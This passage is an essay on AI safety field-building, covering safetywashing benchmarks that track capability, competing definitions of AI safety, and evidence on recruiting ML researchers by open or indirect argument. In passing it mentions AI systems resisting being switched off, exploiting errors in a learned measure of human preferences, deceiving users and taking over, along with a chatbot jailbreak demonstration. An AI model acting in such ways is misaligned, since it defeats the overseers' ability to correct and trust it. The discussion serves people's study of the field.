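Safety research can also be wasted, even if it doesn't speed up capabilities, when it measures something that will improve anyway as models get larger. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), based on an idea from Hendrycks, tested how common this was. It defined safetywashing as presenting capability gains as safety gains.

They first gave each of 26 chat models a capabilities score based on twelve standard tests of knowledge and reasoning:

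capabilities score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂

Each *z* is the model's result on one test, adjusted so that every test has the same average and spread. The weights, *w*, come from principal component analysis, which finds the combination of tests on which the models differ most. That combination captured about 71% of the variation in the results. The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings put the models in the same order, and −100% means the opposite order.

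For image classifiers, they used ordinary accuracy on ImageNet as the measure of capability. These are some of the results:

| What the benchmark is supposed to measure | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Knowledge of ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
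| Resisting computer-generated jailbreaks | GCG | −28.4% |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |
| Classifying naturally confusing photographs | ImageNet-A | 97.9% |
| Resisting small changes to pixels | PGD | −41.8% |

The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the first four safety benchmarks correlated with capability at least as strongly as capability tests usually correlate with each other. About half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated highly with capability, including ETHICS, which Hendrycks had helped create.

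The standard adversarial problem does not have this fault. Among 63 adversarially trained image classifiers, the more accurate ones tended to be worse at resisting small changes to pixels. Making models more capable will therefore not necessarily solve the problem. But Ren and colleagues pointed out that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good. The criticism that small pixel changes are a poor model of real attacks still applies.

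Two benchmarks for the same property can also give very different results. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose one model is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time, while another is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, a common measure in which lower is better, adds a penalty for uncertainty to the calibration error:

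- First model: 0 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21
- Second model: 0 + 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05

The second model gets a better score only because it is more accurate. In the study, language models' Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of only calibration error had a 20.1% correlation. A researcher who used Brier scores to measure calibration could report progress after just training a larger model.

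Ren and colleagues also found direct evidence of drift in robustness research. Early work on corrupted images used measures that controlled for a model's general ability, but later researchers moved to measures that tracked capability more closely. Ren and colleagues suggested that some mislabelling comes from scientists describing ordinary work as safety research to win grants. Any recruiter who offers money therefore risks attracting some researchers who change only how they describe their work.

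The study faults more than newcomers. It calls alignment theory a "counterproductive paradigm" for guiding ML research, because the theory's plausible arguments failed to predict which benchmarks would track capability. One argument was that tiny changes to an image could not fool a superintelligence, and another was that attackers would improve along with defenders. Benchmarks for scalable oversight, a favourite topic of researchers worried about catastrophe, tracked capability especially closely. But the study cannot show that Soares's problem is unreal, since no existing benchmark tests what happens after a sharp left turn.

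A reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the authors' summary of the study, objected that newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety work, so a correlation may partly reflect the history of AI rather than the benchmark. One of the authors agreed that correlations could change with new models and safety techniques, but defended them as a starting point for judging which problems will persist.

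Newer research suggests that avoiding capability tests is not enough. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for risks their designers had specified in advance. Only two were designed to find entirely unforeseen risks. For 79%, the main or only result was the proportion of passes or failures, which counts a rude answer and help with a weapon as equal failures. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those had a principled basis for their levels.

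They also found that well-studied ML problems such as distributional shift rarely appeared in safety benchmarks. Robustness researchers had studied distributional shift for years, but little of their work had reached the people designing safety tests. Recruiting people to a neighbouring problem evidently does not guarantee that safety researchers will adopt even their methods.

### Is robustness already AI safety?

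Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh consider robustness a central part of AI safety, not merely a way into the field. Their database search found 2,666 papers, and they added 117 by following citations from eleven influential works. They kept about one in seven. When they mapped which terms appeared together in titles and abstracts, adversarial attacks and defences formed one of four clusters. The others were safe reinforcement learning, supervised learning, and a large group of terms about people, trust and accountability.

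Engineers in older fields have similar concerns. Aircraft designers need reliable parts, and nuclear engineers plan for unexpected conditions. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argued that defining AI safety by existential risk could exclude researchers, mislead the public about what the field does, and turn people who doubt the risk against safety measures in general. They did not want to stop research on existential risk.

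Their review is good evidence that a great deal of safety research has nothing to do with extinction. But they counted papers and did not ask any researchers why they had avoided the field, so the review is much weaker evidence that talk of extinction drives people away. Their search also ended in November 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, so it missed most of the research that followed.

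In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defended an even broader definition, under which research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. That includes work on bias and privacy as well as extinction. They argued that these harms often share causes. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training data contained both.

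They also described a kind of gatekeeping. Two papers might report similar experiments on current systems, but only one might explain how the results could help with future, more dangerous ones. If AI safety is only about catastrophe, only that paper counts, and its authors probably already accept the argument about catastrophe. A robustness researcher could do equally useful work and still be outside the field.

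But Harding and Kirk-Giannini would not simply replace existential risk with safety engineering. A definition based on engineering methods would leave out many proposals for regulating AI, as well as philosophical arguments about why capable systems might seek power. They wanted funders and political advisers to judge all such work by how much harm it would prevent.

Soares and Bensinger wanted to keep the word "alignment" narrow so that nobody would mistake progress on image classifiers for progress on superintelligence. Using "safety" broadly and "alignment" narrowly would partly address each side's concern, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini would still object to a separate discipline for existential risk, whatever it was called. In response to the worry that catastrophic risks would be neglected without one, they said that work on these risks would still get priority if it deserved it, though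 they suspected that it deserved no more than other work. Defining the terms cannot settle that question, because the answer depends on the size of the risks and the value of the research.

### What depends on the difficulty of alignment

The harm from drift depends heavily on how hard alignment is and how much warning researchers will get. Christiano expected real long-term problems to become much more obvious as AI advanced, and thought ML researchers would then take them up. If so, people who came for easier problems would change direction as the evidence changed, and their experience would be useful. Soares did not expect much more advance evidence than people already had. If Soares is right, researchers who wait for a measurable problem will wait too long, and recruiting more of them will not help much.

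Christiano put the chance of losing most of the future's value at "tens of percent", so he was not assuming that alignment would be easy. Because he expected a field's values to change more slowly than its beliefs, he still wanted many of its members to care about the long term.

Anyone with enough models can check whether a benchmark tracks capability, and the result doesn't depend on how hard alignment is. The amount of harm a capabilities externality does depends partly on that difficulty. Christiano thought that faster progress across all of AI would be roughly neutral for the long term, while Bensinger would have counted it as bad news. Someone who thinks alignment needs decades of work has more reason to agree with Bensinger.

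Critch's warning about false security applies if people mistake irrelevant work for relevant work, which can happen whether alignment is easy or hard. The claim that existential framing excludes researchers doesn't depend on how hard alignment is either. An experimenter could test that claim by sending one group of ML researchers a call for papers on robustness and another group the same call with a paragraph about extinction, then comparing how many in each group submit.

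## Should recruiters have argued openly about catastrophic risk?

A recruiter who leaves extinction risk out of a call for papers might attract more researchers, but those researchers might later feel tricked. Whether they would be right to feel that way depends on what the recruiter left out and why.

### Partial reasons and hidden ones

Suppose a professor wants a student to work on defending image classifiers. She thinks the work would make self-driving cars safer and might also help prevent a catastrophe. If both reasons matter to her and she mentions only the cars, she has given a true but partial reason. If she would not care about the project unless it might help prevent a catastrophe, she has left out her main reason. If she deliberately leads the student to believe she has no other reason, for example by changing the subject when he asks, she has misled him, even if everything she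 said was true.

Dan Hendrycks kept existential risk largely implicit in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which meant mostly leaving out his main reason for the research. He told readers of the Alignment Newsletter that he would have enjoyed writing at length about anomaly detection, which he considered essential for catching engineered microorganisms and deceptive AI systems. His co-author Nicholas Carlini did not yet take such risks seriously, so the paper may have given all of Carlini's reasons but only some of Hendrycks's.

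It is harder to argue that the paper misled anyone. It explained that a powerful system might exploit errors in a learned measure of what people want, and Hendrycks gave his other reasons in public under his own name. The phrase "permanent catastrophe" is more doubtful, because he chose it to avoid the reaction readers would have to "existential risk". Replacing a term readers would recognise with one they would not is closer to misleading them than silence is, although the phrase is also a fair description of the danger.

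In Hendrycks's defence, the problems were worth solving for the reasons the paper gave. Readers could judge whether malware detectors are too easy to fool without knowing what the authors feared. Scientists seldom list their motives, and few readers expect them to. Hendrycks wanted to avoid what he called "needless dismissiveness", because he expected people to reject good problems if they disliked one of the arguments for them.

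Recruits who do not know the goal cannot judge whether their work serves it. A researcher who has heard only about malware will study human attackers, and has no reason to ask whether a defence would survive an AI system that benefits from its mistakes. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, warned that a safety technique that works on current systems but fails on more powerful ones could create a false sense of security. They saw the question of which techniques would keep working as an important source of research problems. Researchers are unlikely to work on that question unless they know about the long-term goal, so silence about motives can make the research worse as well as being unfair to them.

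How much a recruiter should disclose also depends on how much they ask of the researcher. Someone who reads a paper and tries one experiment loses little if its authors had a motive they didn't disclose, but a doctoral student who spends five years on the problem loses much more.

Recruits are likely to lose trust if they find out later that recruiters were worried about catastrophic risk, though nobody seems to have asked researchers recruited in this way whether they felt deceived. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews with 17 experts for FAR.AI (McLean, 2024), AI safety researcher Richard Ngo described a wider distrust of the movement. He thought it did too many things that look like seeking power, such as raising large sums, keeping information secret and recruiting school students. To an outsider, he said, "it's difficult to know how much to trust stated motivations". He wanted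 the movement to earn legitimacy by being open and competent.

Openness did not guarantee trust either. In an interview with Transformer, Naomi Saphra compared academics' attitude toward the AI safety community to suspicion of a religious recruiter, even though that community had argued publicly about extinction for years.

### An agenda that named extinction

Andrew Critch and David Krueger wrote in 2020 that they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length. They suggested four reasons for this and tried to respond to each.

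| Why others had avoided the subject | Critch and Krueger's response |
|---|---|
| Human survival involves so many people, present and future, that it is a difficult goal for one researcher | Invite others into the discussion instead of trying to forecast the future alone |
| Computer scientists did not usually write about the harm their work might do | Discuss the possible side effects of every research direction |
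| Most of the relevant work also helps with smaller problems, which make more concrete examples | Welcome the overlap, because it allows people with different concerns to work together |
| The idea first became popular through science fiction, and press coverage put academics off | Replace the fiction with more careful analysis |

"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety", by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, included familiar ML topics among its 29 research directions, such as getting a model to report its confidence accurately. Critch and Krueger expected researchers to pursue many of these anyway, for reasons unrelated to extinction. The agenda therefore offered bridge problems while being open about its aim of reducing extinction risk.

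Critch and Krueger also disagreed with Amodei and colleagues about what makes a discussion precise. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had avoided extreme scenarios partly because discussing them could become speculative. Critch and Krueger focused on extinction rather than global catastrophe more broadly because extinction was a relatively concrete outcome that nearly everyone wants to avoid. Both positions have some merit, since it is clear what extinction would be but not how AI would cause it.

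They wrote their agenda for people who already had some interest in the subject, so it does not test whether talk of extinction drives away indifferent researchers. They said their main aim was not to persuade anyone that the danger was likely.

### Gates's interviews

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, tried arguing openly with ordinary ML researchers in February and March 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Gates interviewed 97 people for 40 to 60 minutes each. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates chose 92 of them at random from researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 and found the other five through recommendations.

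Gates presented two arguments to each researcher. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off. The researchers were fairly evenly divided on whether each argument was valid.

Gates wrote to 86 of them five or six months later, and 82 replied. Gates reported in *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* that 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it led them to do something new at work. That is a much larger effect than Field found from five minutes of reading. If 15% means about 12 people, Gates did roughly seven hours of interviewing for each person who did something new at work.

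These actions may have been small, however, and the researchers were describing them to the person who had interviewed them. None of those who took action had said during the interview that they would be interested in working on alignment, though 13 of the 55 people who answered a question about working on it were potentially interested. The 15% therefore doesn't measure how many researchers moved into AI safety.

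The sample was also unusual. Gates recalled in an online discussion that fewer than 5% of the conference researchers responded to the invitation, and that those who did were probably friendlier than average, had time to spare or wanted the payment. If 5% agreed to talk and 15% of those did something new, that is fewer than 1% of the people invited.

The invitation "notably didn't mention AI safety". It described a study of how researchers saw AI and the future of the field, and gave an example question about the largest benefits and risks. The most systematic evidence for open argument therefore comes from interviews for which Gates gave a true but incomplete reason. A more explicit invitation might have attracted fewer sceptics, making the results less useful, but it might also have attracted more people ready to change their work.

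One result counts against avoiding the subject of AGI, as Hendrycks did. Hardly anyone who thought AGI would never happen was concerned about the risk, and those who expected it sooner were more interested in alignment research. A recruiter who never mentions AGI has no chance to change the belief that it will never happen. Researchers at higher-ranked universities were also more likely to accept the arguments about risk (a moderate correlation of about 0.37 among 67 people), so the people convinced were not on the margins of the field.

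Nearly all the potentially interested researchers wanted to know more about alignment, or wanted a specific question or a professional incentive. Gates concluded that recruiters should offer concrete projects close to what people already do, not general philosophical ideas. This supports much of the bridge-problem argument, but in a version where recruiters explain the danger before they offer the problem.

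How recruiters present the danger also matters. *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling* tested essays and talks by Stuart Russell, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and others, all of which openly discussed the safety of advanced AI. ML researchers tended to prefer the more technical materials written by and for ML researchers. A recruiter can therefore be open about the risk without relying on the philosophical arguments that Hendrycks expected to fail.

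### Hobbhahn's conversations

Marius Hobbhahn, now head of Apollo Research, reached similar conclusions less formally. In *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022), he described between 100 and 200 conversations over several years, mostly with doctoral students while he was a student in Tübingen. He counted short chats as well as talks and group meetings. Many took place beside a poster that he and a colleague made in about an hour and took to two gatherings of ML doctoral students.

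When he began with existential risk, people were less likely to take him seriously. They could not picture how AI would cause extinction, so they assumed he wanted attention. They were more interested when he began with a technical difficulty, such as the fact that nobody understands how a model reaches its answers. Many found deliberate misuse much more plausible than unintended harm, though they usually became less dismissive of the latter after some discussion.

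A reader objected that people would go on misunderstanding AI safety if its advocates avoided talking about existential risk. Hobbhahn replied that he only wanted to avoid starting with it. Many of his conversations had turned to extinction after about 30 minutes.

He also stopped trying to convince people and began explaining why some researchers were worried. He thought being pressed to agree felt like a visit from Jehovah's Witnesses, a comparison close to Saphra's. If he was right, some of the suspicion came from pressure, and a recruiter could reduce it without hiding anything.

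Few people changed what they worked on. Many instead redescribed their existing research as safety, which Hobbhahn admitted he had once done too. But he knew of some who entered the field because of a conversation with him. He kept no systematic record of what people did next, and both his pitch and his academic standing improved over the years. His account is therefore better evidence about how people react in conversation than about how many can be recruited.

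Hobbhahn found that academics took papers more seriously than blog posts, so after explaining the danger in person, he often sent them *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* or *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. He was using two of the main bridge-problem papers to support direct recruitment.

A course gives people much longer to consider the argument. BlueDot's *2022 AI alignment course impact* found that 123 graduates of that year's course, or 37%, were working roughly full-time on AI safety, up from 18 when the course began. BlueDot estimated that 20 of them, about 6% of all graduates, would not have been doing so without the course. However, BlueDot was evaluating its own course, and people who apply for an alignment course are already curious about alignment.

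### FAR.AI's Alignment Workshops

Recruiters have also argued openly about catastrophic risk to groups of leading researchers. The *San Francisco Alignment Workshop* (2023) brought together 80 prominent ML researchers that February, three months after ChatGPT's release. Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI opened it with a talk called *Confronting the Possibility of AGI*. Christiano spoke about how misalignment could lead to an AI takeover, and Hendrycks spoke about research directions.

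FAR.AI, which now runs the series, held the next workshop in New Orleans that December, just before NeurIPS. FAR.AI wanted to teach ML researchers about safety and help them find collaborators (*What's New at FAR.AI*, 2023). The workshop had 149 participants (*NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023*, 2024). Adam Gleave began his talk with the dangers of misuse and of AI systems acting against people's wishes, then turned to research problems. He pointed out that Alan Turing and Marvin Minsky had worried about losing control of machines, which made the concern harder to dismiss as a recent fashion (*AGI Safety*, transcript). Zico Kolter, who had come from robustness research, showed the audience how to trick a chatbot into explaining how to hotwire a car.

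Good Ventures, a foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, lists a grant of $166,500 for the New Orleans meeting, or about $1,100 per participant. FAR.AI reported positive feedback, but that does not show whether anyone changed what they studied. Many participants already worked on safety at AI companies or nonprofits.

By July 2026, most talks at the *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), which drew nearly 200 people, were about technical problems such as measuring how often a system fails and detecting when a model is deceiving its users, though loss of control was still on the programme. Lim, a newcomer who wrote about the London workshop earlier that year in *My First AI Safety Workshop*, found the conversations more valuable than the talks. Lim also called the event selective, so it may have included few indifferent researchers.

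The experts McLean interviewed disagreed about how bluntly to speak. Four thought that some people put outsiders off with extreme or strange views. Krueger thought the community was too afraid of phrases such as "AI might take over", which he considered clear and good at getting attention. All 17 already took existential risk seriously, so their views are a poor guide to what would persuade people who did not.

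### Different people, or a different order?

Evidence on which researchers respond to open argument and which respond to technical problems is inconsistent, so recruiters can't easily tailor their approach. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* found more sympathy for alignment research among people with five years' experience or less. Hobbhahn likewise found professors the most dismissive, though he had spoken to only a handful. In Gates's interviews, however, age made little difference, and the researchers who accepted the arguments had stronger citation records on average than those who rejected them.

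A researcher's field may matter more. Gates planned to approach more people in reinforcement learning and fewer in computer vision, where researchers seemed less interested in alignment, but warned that the data on fields were too chaotic to trust. If the pattern is real, adversarial examples mostly attracted people from one of the less promising fields for recruiting. An interesting technical problem might have been the only way to reach these researchers, or they might have been especially unlikely to move on from it to alignment.

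The evidence better supports using both approaches on the same person. Hobbhahn began with a technical problem and raised extinction later, while Gates explained the danger first and found that people then asked for a problem to work on. Neither compared the two orders directly, and both talked to people in person. An author cannot answer a reader's doubts, so Hendrycks may still have been right that mentioning extinction in a paper would lose readers.

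Either order can be honest if recruits hear the main reason before they commit. A student who learns about it half an hour into a conversation can still walk away, but one who learns about it after finishing a doctorate has already spent years on the degree.
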